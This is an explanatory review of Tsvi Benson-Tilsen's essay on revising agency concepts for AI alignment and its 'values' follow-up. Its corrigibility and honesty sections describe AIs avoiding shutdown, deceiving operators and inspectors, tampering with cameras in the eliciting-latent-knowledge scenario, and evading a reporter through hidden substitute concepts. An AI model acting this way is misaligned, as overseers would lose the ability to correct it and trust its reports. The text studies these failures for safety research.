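# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "A hermeneutic net for agency" and its method for revising concepts in AI alignment

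## What does the essay say is wrong with our concepts of agency?

*A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) is an essay on research method in AI alignment by the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as tsvibt. Alignment is the problem of making a highly capable AI that has the effects people would want. Agency is the capacity to pursue ends by choosing actions, and Benson-Tilsen treats it as a family of linked concepts: goal, belief, decision, self and others, and many more. He argues that researchers' current versions of these concepts are too confused to build an aligned AI with. He proposes analysing all of them together, a method he calls "just the obvious thing to try" and "not sophisticated or tested".

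Benson-Tilsen finished the essay on 4 September 2023 for his own blog and later crossposted it to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where alignment researchers publish and argue. When a reader asked why his posts take so long to reach LessWrong, he said that waiting makes him feel less like he is writing for that audience.

According to the *Our Team* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, Benson-Tilsen joined full time in June 2017, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic. He had already collaborated on "Logical Induction", a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. MIRI has long been associated with agent foundations, the theoretical and largely mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and stay stable. He had been doing this work for about six years when he wrote the essay. Mother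 Jones (2026) reported that after seven years at MIRI he concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to solve the problem. Seven years from June 2017 is mid-2024, when MIRI (2024) parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, though the announcement names only Scott Garrabrant. Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024, and his profile on the funding site Manifund now gives his field as "human intelligence enhancement".

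### Corrigibility, and what a utility function leaves out

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "hopeworthy" if it is worth pursuing because it might lead to a solution. Every hopeworthy route to alignment that he can see starts from a pretheoretical concept, an everyday idea that people use intuitively before anyone has made it precise. He supports this with a worked example, corrigibility, rather than a survey.

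A corrigible AI accepts and supports correction by its makers. MIRI researchers proposed this goal in 2014, according to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had reason to think AIs would not be corrigible by default, because almost any goal gives an AI grounds to avoid being switched off, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later described a deeper version of the goal, set out in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which is to build an agent that reasons about itself the way its programmers reason about it. The programmers think the AI is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it should check with them before doing anything drastic. Ideally the AI would think all of this too, and would also doubt its own calculations,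 including its calculation of what its programmers would say. Yudkowsky hopes that some compact principle underlies this way of reasoning, one that would be the same if aliens were building the AI.

The obvious way to formalize an agent's uncertainty about its goals produces an agent that acts as if it had no doubts. The agent is given several candidate utility functions (rules that score possible states of the world), U₁, U₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …, which Arbital describes as adding up its uncertainty and plunging ahead. That sum is itself a utility function, so an agent certain of that function would choose the same action.

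Tying the uncertainty to the programmers does not solve the problem. It gives the agent a reason to learn about them, and a sufficiently advanced agent might take them apart molecule by molecule, update on what it found, and then act without further caution. One reader of the page suggested giving high prior probability to utility functions that reward only a small target and severely punish everything else, so that the agent takes small steps until it is surer. That would make the agent cautious for a while, but only because of the size of the penalties, and the caution would end once the agent had satisfied its own formula. Yudkowsky wants an agent that allows for the formula being wrong and does not treat that possibility as just another quantity to average over.

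So the formalization keeps part of the intuitive idea (the goal is uncertain, and the programmers are evidence about it) but loses the deference. Benson-Tilsen says that other technical replacements capture different parts and fail in the same way, though he does not go through them. The intuitive version seems to work only because it relies on words like "error", "correct", "mistaken" and "flaw". Something is an error relative to what somebody wanted, so these words draw on our intuitions about human wanting. He can roughly imagine believing himself flawed at every level, including in how he fixes his flaws, while something outside him exerts the right sort of control. He cannot say what that state of mind consists of, and he thinks nobody else can say it well enough to build it.

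Benson-Tilsen argues from cases like this that some of our concepts are confused, because they are inexplicit, we use them inconsistently, or they lump several things together. Others are clear but could never serve the purpose we want them for. More fundamentally, he says, we do not know what kind of element in a mind determines the mind's effects on the world.

### A dialogue about an honest AI

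Benson-Tilsen uses a dialogue to show what goes wrong when we assume a confused concept is good enough to start with. The speakers are Ḥaḥam and Rasha, Hebrew for "wise" and "wicked". Ḥaḥam plans to align an AI by making it honest, and Rasha keeps asking how Ḥaḥam would do that.

In Ḥaḥam's first version, people ask the AI what each of its plans would lead to and how sure it is, and they reject any plan that it does not confidently expect to turn out well. Rasha replies that this filter cannot supply good plans. Unless something points the AI's search towards large effects that people like, all of its plans will have large effects that they dislike. The filter will then reject every plan, and the AI will do nothing, so it will be aligned only in the way that a sponge is. Ḥaḥam then proposes to use honesty at an earlier stage, by asking the AI what it is trying to do and correcting that. Rasha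 points out that this changes the question, since it is fairly clear how to ask for and test a report on what will happen, but much less clear how to do so for a report on what the AI "wants".

To make the AI honest, Ḥaḥam would train a second system, a reporter, to find where the AI stores its information and read it out. Rasha grants that this could work for facts people can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, because the trainers can compare the readout with the truth. But Rasha objects that it gives no assurance about facts they can't check, and an aligned AI will eventually have to handle ideas that no human has had. Ḥaḥam answers that accurate reporting is a simple notion and may well generalize. Rasha concedes that it might, but replies that a reporter able to follow a superior mind and explain it to people would itself be very intelligent, so getting it to pursue even a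 simple goal brings back much of the alignment problem. Finally, Ḥaḥam argues that the reporter can be far weaker than the AI and rely on the AI's ideas, and that the AI would struggle to think in secret.

Rasha has two answers to this. The first concerns what an honest report would be. Suppose a grandmaster makes a move to weaken a pawn chain, and someone tries to explain it to a beginner who has no concept of a pawn chain. They can spell it out (the bishop attacks this pawn, which defends that pawn, which defends another), but a beginner who follows the whole explanation has learned a new concept rather than received a translation into concepts they already had. The second answer concerns selection pressure. Suppose people delete whatever the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate humans. If that knowledge is useful, the AI will tend to develop a substitute that serves the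 same purpose in a form the reporter does not recognize. Benson-Tilsen calls these substitutes conceptual Doppelgängers. The more people rely on the reporter to edit the AI, the more strongly they select for whatever the reporter misses.

Benson-Tilsen argues that Ḥaḥam lost sight of what made honesty attractive. An honest agent, as we picture it, speaks from the same viewpoint it acts from, "looking out from behind the same eyes", so it can report whatever drives its plans. This assumes a mind so integrated that, for any given proposition, it behaves in all cases as if the proposition were true or in all cases as if it were false. A reporter attached to a separate AI doesn't provide this integration. The reporter was a reasonable engineering idea, but choosing it meant giving up the hope for this kind of honesty before the work began.

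The hope itself is open to doubt, because people do not meet that standard of integration. Many honest people act on assumptions they would deny. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this when he warns, later in the essay, that the properties we read into other minds may not hold even of our own. If no mind is that integrated, then Ḥaḥam was right to settle for less, even if he didn't notice he was doing so.

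### The real proposal behind the reporter

The reporter comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which asks readers to imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as a plan that protects it. Yet to forecast the doctored video correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering. One therefore adds a reporter that shares the predictor's computations and trains it on questions easy enough for people to be sure of the answers, in the hope that it will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

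The proposal came with its own counterexample. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give identical answers to the easy questions, so training doesn't favour the honest one, and if the human labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator. This is a sharper form of Rasha's point about unchecked facts, made almost two years earlier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping is easy in the simplest case, where the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space and the reporter searches those points to tell a person where the diamond is. It is harder in the chess beginner's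 case, because the person's model can't represent the answer.

Benson-Tilsen says that the dialogue is fiction and that the researchers behind the proposal seem "perfectly aware" that such concepts are problematic. The proposal supports his reading of them. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are "not philosophically fraught", like whether a camera shows what is really in the room, and set aside what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They dropped the comprehensive notion of honesty because they thought that answers to even very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. If so, nobody would need to repair the richer concept, and Benson-Tilsen disagrees with them on this point.

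Work on reading beliefs out of language models has advanced since then, mostly on facts that experimenters can check, like Rasha's example of the cheese in the maze. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to keep secrets and found that elicitation techniques, with or without access to the models' internals, helped auditors uncover them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion was valid, scoring exactly 50 per cent. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 on the same measure, so much of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already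 visible in its outputs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that detectors relying on a model's reports about itself transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another, and *AgentDecept* (2026) repeats a warning against treating a classifier's score as direct access to what a model believes.

### Keep the concept, formalize it or drop it

Ḥaḥam's mistake is one of three things that people commonly do with a confused concept, and Benson-Tilsen thinks each has a price.

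Researchers can keep using a loose concept as it is. It has the advantage that it can stretch to meet every demand that made the idea worth hoping for, but it stays ambiguous and inconsistent and doesn't guide the work. Alternatively, they can formalize the part they know how to formalize, as with a utility function for corrigibility or a trained reporter for honesty. This gives them something they can analyse precisely and build on, but the part they leave out may be what gave them hope.

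The remaining option is to discard the concept, or keep it only as suggestive poetry. This is sometimes right, as with anger. Nobody should try to align an AI by making sure it never feels anger, so alignment loses nothing by discarding that concept. Discarding other concepts means losing the promising approaches that relied on them. People accept this loss because they expect to be rid of the confusion, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that in many cases the confusion remains. He calls some confusions essential, meaning that any successful approach to alignment will have to resolve them, whatever vocabulary it starts from.

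Benson-Tilsen's main candidate for revision is the cluster of value, intention, wanting, goal, trying and motive. These concepts are confused, formal ideas like the utility function do not fix them, and a researcher might understandably want to do without them. But the way we can see for an AI to be extremely useful is for it to choose actions by their expected consequences. Something must then determine which consequences it steers towards, and that raises the question of what it wants again, even if we use a different word. For instance, a theorist might say that a system has no goals and just carries out the plan with the best score. "Score" then has the role that "goal" had, and nobody has explained where the score comes from or whether it will stay the same as the system learns.

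Benson-Tilsen compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, an old programmers' joke that any large enough program in a plainer language than Lisp, such as C or Fortran, ends up containing a slow and buggy homemade version of half of Lisp. Lisp is a programming language with unusually powerful general features. He suspects that people who do without the concept of wanting will likewise turn out to need it and rebuild it badly, and he uses the word Doppelgänger for their makeshift copies too. The problem has then moved somewhere else in the theory, as in a shell game, though locally it seems to have gone away.

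The argument about consequences is strong but limited. If a system reliably pushes the world in some direction, something must explain why it pushes in that direction. It is less clear that the everyday concept of wanting can explain this, and Benson-Tilsen allows for that. He thinks we have yet to understand what we *currently* call wanting, and that it may look quite different once we do. The comparison with Lisp is weaker. A programmer can compare a clumsy program with Lisp and see which half of Lisp somebody rebuilt, but nobody has a finished theory of wanting, so it is hard to check whether a given framework contains a bad copy of that theory.

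### Does clarity come with research?

Benson-Tilsen writes out a sensible reply for Ḥaḥam. The everyday idea of honesty may be imprecise, but researchers can start with what it gives them today. If they work on concrete questions and stay in touch with reality, they will come to understand minds more clearly, until they can take on the hard part. Much of science has gone this way. Whether researchers are confused about agency in a damaging way is a separate dispute, and Ḥaḥam need not deny that they are, because he claims only that research is how they stop being confused.

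Benson-Tilsen calls the reply "true enough". Rasha's objection is that Ḥaḥam is barely moving toward his original goal, and cannot tell because he stopped tracking it when he swapped the original intuition for something he could work on. The clarity he gains will be about that substitute.

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, his later advice to newcomers, argues that ordinary science is "great" but "too slow to solve alignment". He says people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are searching under the streetlight, where it is easy to look. In the comments he compares the task to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology. He likens some work on the internals of neural networks to learning to grind stone, which may lead to telescopes and much later to camera lenses. These are useful, but they don't get anyone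 to the moon. He acknowledges that he offers no evidence for these claims, and says his only credentials are that he tried to solve the problem for about a decade.

The history of the reporter gives Benson-Tilsen some support. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but in 2026 researchers were still warning one another that a classifier's score is not a belief. However, we would also expect slow progress if the problem is simply hard, and in that case people who analyse concepts will be slow too.

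The same history also includes concrete research that kept its purpose in view. Christiano and colleagues identified the human simulator by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. Benson-Tilsen recommends this game and tells newcomers to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He advises them to start with complete proposals for a safe and useful AI, because someone who works only on components never learns to spot a shell game. For example, a breaker who asks only whether the reporter detects a tampered camera has no reason to ask what the AI is trying to achieve.

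## Why work on many concepts at once, and how is it done?

Benson-Tilsen thinks, for three reasons, that work on alignment's concepts will stall if it repairs one bad concept, such as wanting, and then moves on to the next. His list of concepts that need work has 104 words in fifteen groups, from "agency" and "optimization" through "belief", "goal" and "flaw" to "time", "world" and "self", and he doesn't present it as complete.

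### Why repairing one concept at a time stalls

Questions about one concept lead to questions about others. To improve a concept C, a researcher looks at statements that use C and asks what C would have to mean for them to be true and useful. The researcher has already learned the easy lessons from these statements, so to learn more they have to examine every word more closely, including the word for some other concept D that is no clearer than C. Then D needs work too, and statements about D bring in further concepts. For example, someone studying corrigibility may start from the idea that a corrigible agent believes it is flawed, and then have to ask what a flaw is and what it takes for an agent to believe something about itself. Benson-Tilsen says that careful analysis ends in gridlock this way. He compares the connected concepts to Indra's net, an infinite net with a jewel at every crossing,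 in which each jewel reflects all the others. He adds that relatively few of the connections between concepts are essential, but he doesn't explain how to tell which ones are.

A missing concept is also easy to overlook. When something doesn't fit, people usually find it odd and move on, patch their theory, or dismiss the puzzle as incoherent. They stretch their old concepts just enough to answer the immediate question, even if the answers are unclear or inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen calls this "just-in-time philosophy" because people revise their concepts only when a nearby problem requires it.

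His example of someone following up such a gap is Yudkowsky, who applied timeless decision theory to Newcomb's problem in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In that problem, a predictor with a perfect record lets a player take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. The closed box already holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Players who take only the closed box leave with $1 million and players who take both leave with $1,000, yet the contents can no longer change, so taking both always seems to add $1,000.

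Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes and say that the predictor is simply rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky's newer theory treats the player's decision as the output of a computation, with which the prediction is correlated, and recommends taking only the closed box. Benson-Tilsen speculates that this theory came from noticing that the "irrational" choice did better and that the arguments against that choice were flawed.

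The example fits Benson-Tilsen's point only loosely. Philosophers did not overlook Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick introduced it to them in 1969, and by Yudkowsky's account it split decision theory into two camps. Yudkowsky also cites a 2007 paper that found both theories fatally flawed and expressed hope for another, so not everyone assumed that one camp must be right. Yudkowsky's own solution changed how theorists represent a decision, but it extended an existing mathematics of cause and effect, which looks more like repairing one concept than repairing a hundred.

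Even a researcher who sees a gap may struggle to leave the old concepts behind, because they need those concepts to ask their questions. Suppose every question about an AI's values relies on the everyday idea of values, and everyone examines the same parts of that idea. Their answers will all neglect the other parts, however many questions they ask. Researchers normally change their concepts in steps and keep the changes that help. If several changes help only in combination, and each makes things worse by itself, this approach will reject them all. Benson-Tilsen compares changing many concepts at once to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of most of the wall and has to land on several holds at the same time.

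Benson-Tilsen grants that science and mathematics work, because questioning can confront people with something other than their existing ideas. He conjectures that alignment needs leaps, but allows that steps may be enough in the long run, so the disagreement is mainly about speed. He also says that good examples are hard to give, because a person finds one only by taking the slower route, and it may mean little to someone with different confusions. He may be right, but this leaves the conjecture with very little evidence that others can check.

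### What a better concept has to do

Before changing a concept, a researcher needs some idea of what would make it better. Benson-Tilsen describes five kinds of criteria, or demands on a concept, and derives them all from the aim of thinking in a way that leads to good outcomes.

A concept should have a meaning that makes the statements people need it for true and useful. It also has to support the definitions that rely on it. If people define optimization in terms of "world", then "world" has to be good enough for everything they want to do with optimization. A concept may also have to serve a practical task. Someone writing a program to display a rotating object needs an idea of rotation from which they can work out how to store the object's position and update the picture.

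The fourth kind covers the ordinary virtues of a concept, such as simplicity, generality and precision. Benson-Tilsen's example of failure is a definition of "values" that ties together two ideas, the function an agent uses to score possible worlds and something about how the agent settles ambiguities in earlier versions of that function. Finally, a concept should capture the intuitions and examples that people started from, or explain what lay behind them.

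### The procedure

To analyse a concept X, Benson-Tilsen asks what X is, why he wants to talk about X, and how he could best talk, with or without X, to serve those reasons. He expands this into a longer procedure:

1. Start with a hopeworthy idea and pick a concept in it. Clarifying the concept should either sharpen the hope or end it.
2. Unpack the concept. Collect clear examples, clear non-examples, near misses on both sides, and cases where it isn't obvious that the question makes sense. Write down its intuitive cores, such as a definition, a central example or an ideal it should meet, and look for cases that separate them. Compare it with similar concepts and with formal versions. Ask what people who use the word were trying to get at, even if they were confused.
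3. Collect the demands on the concept and find where they conflict. Note what each formal version fails to do. Ask whether the concept can go altogether and, if it can't, exactly why not. Benson-Tilsen added this question after Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing a concept may bias a thinker towards keeping it.
4. Make new concepts. A thinker can split a vague concept into clusters, combine or adjust existing ones, or restate a thought many times while avoiding the usual words. They can also write out a thought they can't quite express as a long, concrete situation and then try to compress it, as the chess beginner does on grasping what a pawn chain is. A worthwhile new concept should get a new word.
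5. Carry each change through the neighbouring concepts. Restate the examples and statements using the new concept, and see whether they are clearer and what they now require of other concepts. Then revise neighbours together, asking which version of C and which version of D make the best sense of a statement that uses both. Alternate between this detailed work and the overall problem, so that effort goes to the confusions that matter most.

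Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, and Benson-Tilsen gives little guidance there. He says to make concepts "somehow", and that generating adequate ones is an unboundedly complex task.

The method differs from a hundred separate analyses in its rule for stopping. A researcher moves on from a concept when it is ready to help with the next one, even if they are far from fully understanding it. Benson-Tilsen's example starts with "action" and goes on to "decision". Someone analysing "decision" will soon come to a statement such as "a decision is when an agent selects an action". If they have already prepared "action", they will have a list of clear and doubtful cases (sneezes, habits and slips of the tongue, say) and can immediately ask which of these an agent selects. Otherwise, they must stop to begin a new inquiry into action, which raises further questions of its own.

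Benson-Tilsen calls this a brute-force method and puts "at once" in quotation marks. If each of his 104 words had only three candidate meanings, there would be 3¹⁰⁴ ways to combine them, or about 4 × 10⁴⁹, so researchers would have to take concepts one after another and return to them often. The words also form 5,356 pairs, and the method can be manageable only if he is right that few of the connections are essential. He asks for only as much preparation as is feasible with reasonable effort. This stopping rule is vague, because nobody knows exactly what help the next concept will need until they reach it.

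### An example: deceiving the operators

Benson-Tilsen works through the beginning of one example, starting from the statement "a corrigible agent doesn't optimize to deceive the operators" (the people in charge of the AI). For the statement to be true, "corrigible" must exclude agents that do optimize to deceive the operators. For it to be useful, "optimize", "deceive" and "operators" must have meanings that leave no loopholes, so that an agent that fits the description really doesn't trick people. "Optimization" must also work in other statements, such as his suggestion that strong and wide-ranging optimization is naturally fully general.

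He then uses a definition of an optimization process as something that controls the world so that it ends up in a small set of possible worlds. If operators inspect an AI's internals, the AI could trick them through the way it thinks. If "world" covered only things outside the AI, this trick would not count as controlling the world, or therefore as optimization. An AI could then deceive its inspectors and still qualify as corrigible, so "world" has to include the agent's own way of thinking.

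Benson-Tilsen stops there. The rest of the example is an illustration of how the remaining steps might go, and is not his.

Unpacking "world" gives some clear cases, such as a diamond in a vault, the camera pointed at it and the operators' beliefs about it. The AI's stored plans now belong on the list too. The calculation the AI is performing at this moment is a harder case. One common formal picture separates the agent from the world, with actions going out and observations coming in. It therefore leaves the AI's own thinking out of the world, but the statement about deception depends on including it.

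A researcher has to keep something like "world", because the statement about wide-ranging optimization needs something for the optimization to range over. For the statement about deception, it would be enough to talk about whatever the operators' beliefs depend on, since that covers both cameras and internals.

But including the AI's thinking in the world creates a conflict. Every thought changes the AI's internal state, so every thought now controls the world a little. An AI with ideas too advanced for its inspectors might mislead them just by thinking, and the definition doesn't distinguish it from an AI that disguises its plans. A researcher could revise "optimize" so that an AI optimizes for a result only if it would find another route when something blocks the first. By this definition, an AI optimizes to deceive only if it would adopt a new disguise once inspectors learned to read the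 old one, which excludes an AI that is merely hard to follow.

The researcher then has to check this change against other cases, including Rasha's conceptual Doppelgängers, which also take a new form each time the inspectors catch up. But the training process may find the new form without the AI trying to hide anything. Whether this counts as the agent deceiving its operators depends on whether the training process is part of the agent, so "agent" is the next concept to prepare. The researcher can leave "world" for now, because they have a set of cases and a definite question to use in working on "agent".

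Benson-Tilsen's part of the example rules out any account of deception that ignores what goes on inside the AI, which is a real result. But he reached it by following definitions from corrigibility to optimization to "world", which is ordinary conceptual analysis. An example with three linked concepts can't show whether preparing a hundred would work better.

### The hermeneutic circle and the lack of a foundation

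Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. In the traditional hermeneutic circle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, readers must understand a whole text to understand its parts properly, and must understand the parts to understand the whole. They go back and forth, revising their assumptions about each. Benson-Tilsen describes the circle as running between a text and its context. In his method, changing one concept changes the context for neighbouring concepts, and those concepts in turn change how people understand the first.

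He also has in mind the kind of interpretation needed when a message contains an idea that the hearer's concepts can't express. Translating such a message mostly means acquiring a new idea. People studying agency are in this position when they try to understand themselves, because they are their own main examples of minds. The word "net" suggests a structure spread across many concepts that might catch confusions, and alludes to Indra's net.

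Benson-Tilsen says that concepts have no single overall order from less to more grounded, so his approach has no basic set from which to build the others. People can still explain one concept in terms of others, as the definition above explains optimization in terms of world, control and possibility. But someone else could reasonably explain control as keeping the world within a small set of possibilities, which is close to explaining it in terms of optimization.

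Two established philosophical methods resemble this one, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't make the comparison himself. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) shows how to define a group of new terms together by the roles they play in the theory that introduces them. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis gives the example of a detective who explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. The names refer to whichever three people uniquely fit the story, and listeners can work out who they are because they already understand the other words. Lewis holds the theory and the older words fixed while he defines the new ones, whereas in a hermeneutic net "world" and "control" are as open to revision as "corrigible", and so are the statements that contain them. Lewis does allow for small mistakes in the story, though, and he leaves open whether terms keep their meanings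 when scientists later revise a theory. Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls proposed for ethics, is closer to Benson-Tilsen's method. People adjust their principles and judgments, revising either, until the two are consistent. In the wide version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, they also take account of arguments and background theories. Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on replacing the concepts that people use to state their principles and judgments, and his test is whether the new concepts help to build an aligned AI.

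Lewis thought that two circular definitions could both be correct. For example, people might define red as the property that causes sensations of red, and define those sensations as the ones that red things cause. But he noted that nobody could learn both meanings from these definitions alone. A hermeneutic net has a similar problem, because its concepts could come to fit one another and still be wrong about minds. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking concepts against examples and practical tasks, not just against other definitions.

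It is less clear what a researcher should revise when a concept conflicts with a statement. Papineau (1996) asks exactly which assumptions are supposed to contribute to definitions of Lewis's kind, and the same question arises here. If an attractive concept of corrigibility makes the statement about deception false, the researcher could reject either one. Benson-Tilsen has no general rule for choosing, and relies on the researcher's sense of what matters most for alignment.

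## What has the method produced, and how have readers judged it?

In November 2025, about two years after the essay, Benson-Tilsen published a three-part follow-up, "A hermeneutic Movement of the idea of values", which applies the essay's approach to the word "values". The first two parts are "Ah Motiva 1: Words about values" and "Ah Motiva 2: Relating values and novelty", and the third is about the context of the concept. The series only begins to test the method, since "value" belongs to just one of the fifteen groups on his list, along with "goal", "want" and "motive". In the second part, he makes a general claim about values, finds a counterexample, and coins a term to deal with it.

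### Values as a promise

In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen starts from the problem of making a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgement of its human operators. He turns this into a demand that a mind's values should allow people to specify the direction of its ultimate effects. The demand also applies to the concept of values, which is good enough only if it makes the demand clear, testable and useful.

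Our present concepts don't meet this standard, since they come mostly from our familiarity with human wanting. *Human wanting* (2023) had already said that people must spell these ideas out and create new ones to understand what wanting could be like in a strong and fast-growing mind. He therefore treats "values" as a promissory note, a bet that people who start from today's idea and keep revising it will end up with concepts that meet the standard.

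For this reason he declines to define the word at the start. He grants that a definition would pick out clear examples, stay fixed during the analysis and lend itself to mathematics. But it would also cut the idea off from related ideas, and he compares a concept with sharp borders to a small patch of a net, "which is to say, not a net". He prefers to use several provisional concepts that together mark out a region and can shift as the inquiry goes on.

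This makes the work harder to criticize, because an author who hasn't said what values are can answer any counterexample by saying he meant something else. Benson-Tilsen avoids the problem in this case by stating his main claim for every notion of value, so a single exception would refute it.

### Friendship, blueberries and parliament

Benson-Tilsen claims that values are "essentially diasystemic". He means that a value consists of many parts of the mind and cuts across all of them, rather than being a single part with its own location and a standard way of connecting to the rest.

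His first example is friendship. A person notices a friend in the street sooner than a slight acquaintance, and if the two have drifted apart, noticing the friend can revive the friendship. Skills that work better with the friend's help also bring the friend to mind. Benson-Tilsen asks what would be left if someone deleted all of a person's "mere models" of the friend. The person might still feel warmth on seeing the friend, but the feeling could soon fade, with nothing to draw the two back into their old habits.

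Benson-Tilsen himself raises the objection that human values may be tangled up with everything else only because evolution produces messy designs, and that a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from its abilities. He answers "Maybe!" and makes only the narrower claim that human values are like this at present. Even that may be partly temporary, because a person could write down that so-and-so is a good friend and store the note somewhere they trust.

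He then looks for a reason why any mind's values might have to be spread out. When he picks blueberries, the circuits that control his hands are suited to the hands he has, his visual system has learned to recognize blueberries, and his memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. He argues that these parts do more than carry out a preference that sits deeper in the brain, because he can't like blueberries without knowing what they are, and he knows what they are through dealing with them. Different hands would work too, but something has to do what hands do.

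This reply explains how a person acquires a liking better than it explains what the liking consists of. Someone who loses the use of their hands doesn't stop liking blueberries. Benson-Tilsen could answer that sight and memory take over, but then no particular part of the mind is essential, and the claim is only that a value needs some connection to the thing valued. He makes this general point himself when he says that values depend on reference, a thought's ability to pick out the thing it is about.

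Benson-Tilsen argues that reference has to stay open to discoveries. People who believed that whales were fish could still care about whales, and their concern carried over once they learned otherwise. An element of a mind that must cope with whatever the mind learns next can't have all its connections fixed in advance. Benson-Tilsen asks whether every open element must therefore be spread through the mind, and his third example persuades him that not every one must be.

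People who value a parliamentary system want to settle questions by debate, negotiation and votes, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. This value is open and can govern almost any subject, but it isn't made out of the things it governs. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a table, which touches and holds up everything on it but remains a separate object. So at least one value isn't diasystemic, and the general claim fails.

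Beyond the refutation, he uses the example to show which values last. If a new technology shifts power away from a parliament whose members don't understand it, the parliament may still handle every matter that comes before it. But people who use the technology have no reason to defer to the parliament, and they will eventually replace it. The same could happen with a new way of thinking. Even to ban it, the parliament would need an "Understanding Police" who grasped it well enough to recognize it in disguise. A commitment to a procedure therefore survives in a growing mind only if it can extend to new ways of thinking as well as new objects.

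Benson-Tilsen calls such elements "transsystemic", meaning they point from inside a system to what lies beyond it. Curiosity is another example. Someone who is curious about ants has provisional concepts of ants, and curiosity drives them to revise those concepts. Benson-Tilsen had been treating openness and being spread out as possibly the same property. He now treats them as two properties that can occur separately or together, and he thinks human curiosity has both.

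### What an engineer could do with this

A utility function needs a way to describe the world states it scores. People who value parliament have a view about who should rank budgets and laws, not a ranking of their own in mind. Benson-Tilsen accepts that someone could work out a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions. Doing so in advance would require a language for describing every possible world, and might require simulating the proceedings in full.

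A defender of utility functions could express this value more briefly by giving a high score to any history in which parliament made the decisions and a low score to the rest. The difficulty is then entirely in what "parliament made the decisions" means. The phrase may not apply if members vote on bills that AI advisers wrote and that the members can't follow. An agent maximizing the score might also stage as many votes as possible, or frighten members into keeping the system forever. Benson-Tilsen's distinction is useful here because it shows that the formula assumes a concept that still serves its purpose when circumstances change.

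The analysis also gives a new description of corrigibility. Benson-Tilsen groups it with values that create or change other values by interpreting the mind they belong to. One of his examples is a person who concludes that God gave them a voice so that they could sing. The person now sees the voice they already had as an instrument and has a new aim. A corrigible AI would interpret itself as the work of people attempting something difficult. If it found a plan that looked excellent, it would consider that both the plan and its standard for judging plans might result from a mistake in how they built it. It would regard its goals as stand-ins for a goal it doesn't know. This is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than a weighted average of utility functions is, because the agent also doubts the way it evaluates things.

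But an engineer couldn't build anything from it, because Benson-Tilsen doesn't say what a transsystemic value would look like in a neural network, how to train one, or how to tell a model that has one from a model that only talks as if it did. Openness also conflicts with the demand he began with. Operators want to specify the direction of a mind's effects, but a commitment to a procedure leaves the outcome undecided until the procedure has run. He would need to explain which procedures people can safely leave open, and the parliament example doesn't help.

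The claim about spread-out values at least suggests a test. Researchers could train a language model to have some preference, try to remove it by changing the model's internals, and measure how much related knowledge is lost. If they could remove the preference without losing much of that knowledge, that would count against extending the claim from people to language models.

### The failures he expected

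The 2023 essay ends with a list of difficulties, several of which apply to this later work. One is the balance between "babble", producing many candidate ideas, and "prune", throwing out the bad ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part of making concepts is coming up with anything both new and possibly useful. But producing more candidates doesn't help much if criticism is weak, because they will all share the same mistaken assumptions and fail to address the same impossibility proofs. The parliament example shows good pruning, but he supplied both the claim and the criticism, and a person working alone will find it hard to notice an assumption that affects both.

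He calls another danger "Wittgenstein's tarpit", after the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The method includes asking what a word means, and it is sometimes healthy to ask whether the word means anything at all, but the trap is to doubt this automatically. If someone explains "goal" in terms of "choice", a critic can object that "choice" has no clear meaning either, and repeat the objection against every further explanation. Benson-Tilsen thinks this scares people away from revising concepts systematically. His refusal to define values exposes him to such a critic, since he can't point to a definition and has to show that the provisional idea is useful.

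Two more difficulties come from the subject itself. Many parts of a mind make sense only in the context of the whole, which nobody understands. Agents also change, so any concept that describes an agent has to allow for what the agent may become. Very advanced agents will have elements that are new to us, and these could make even the elements we understand work in unfamiliar ways.

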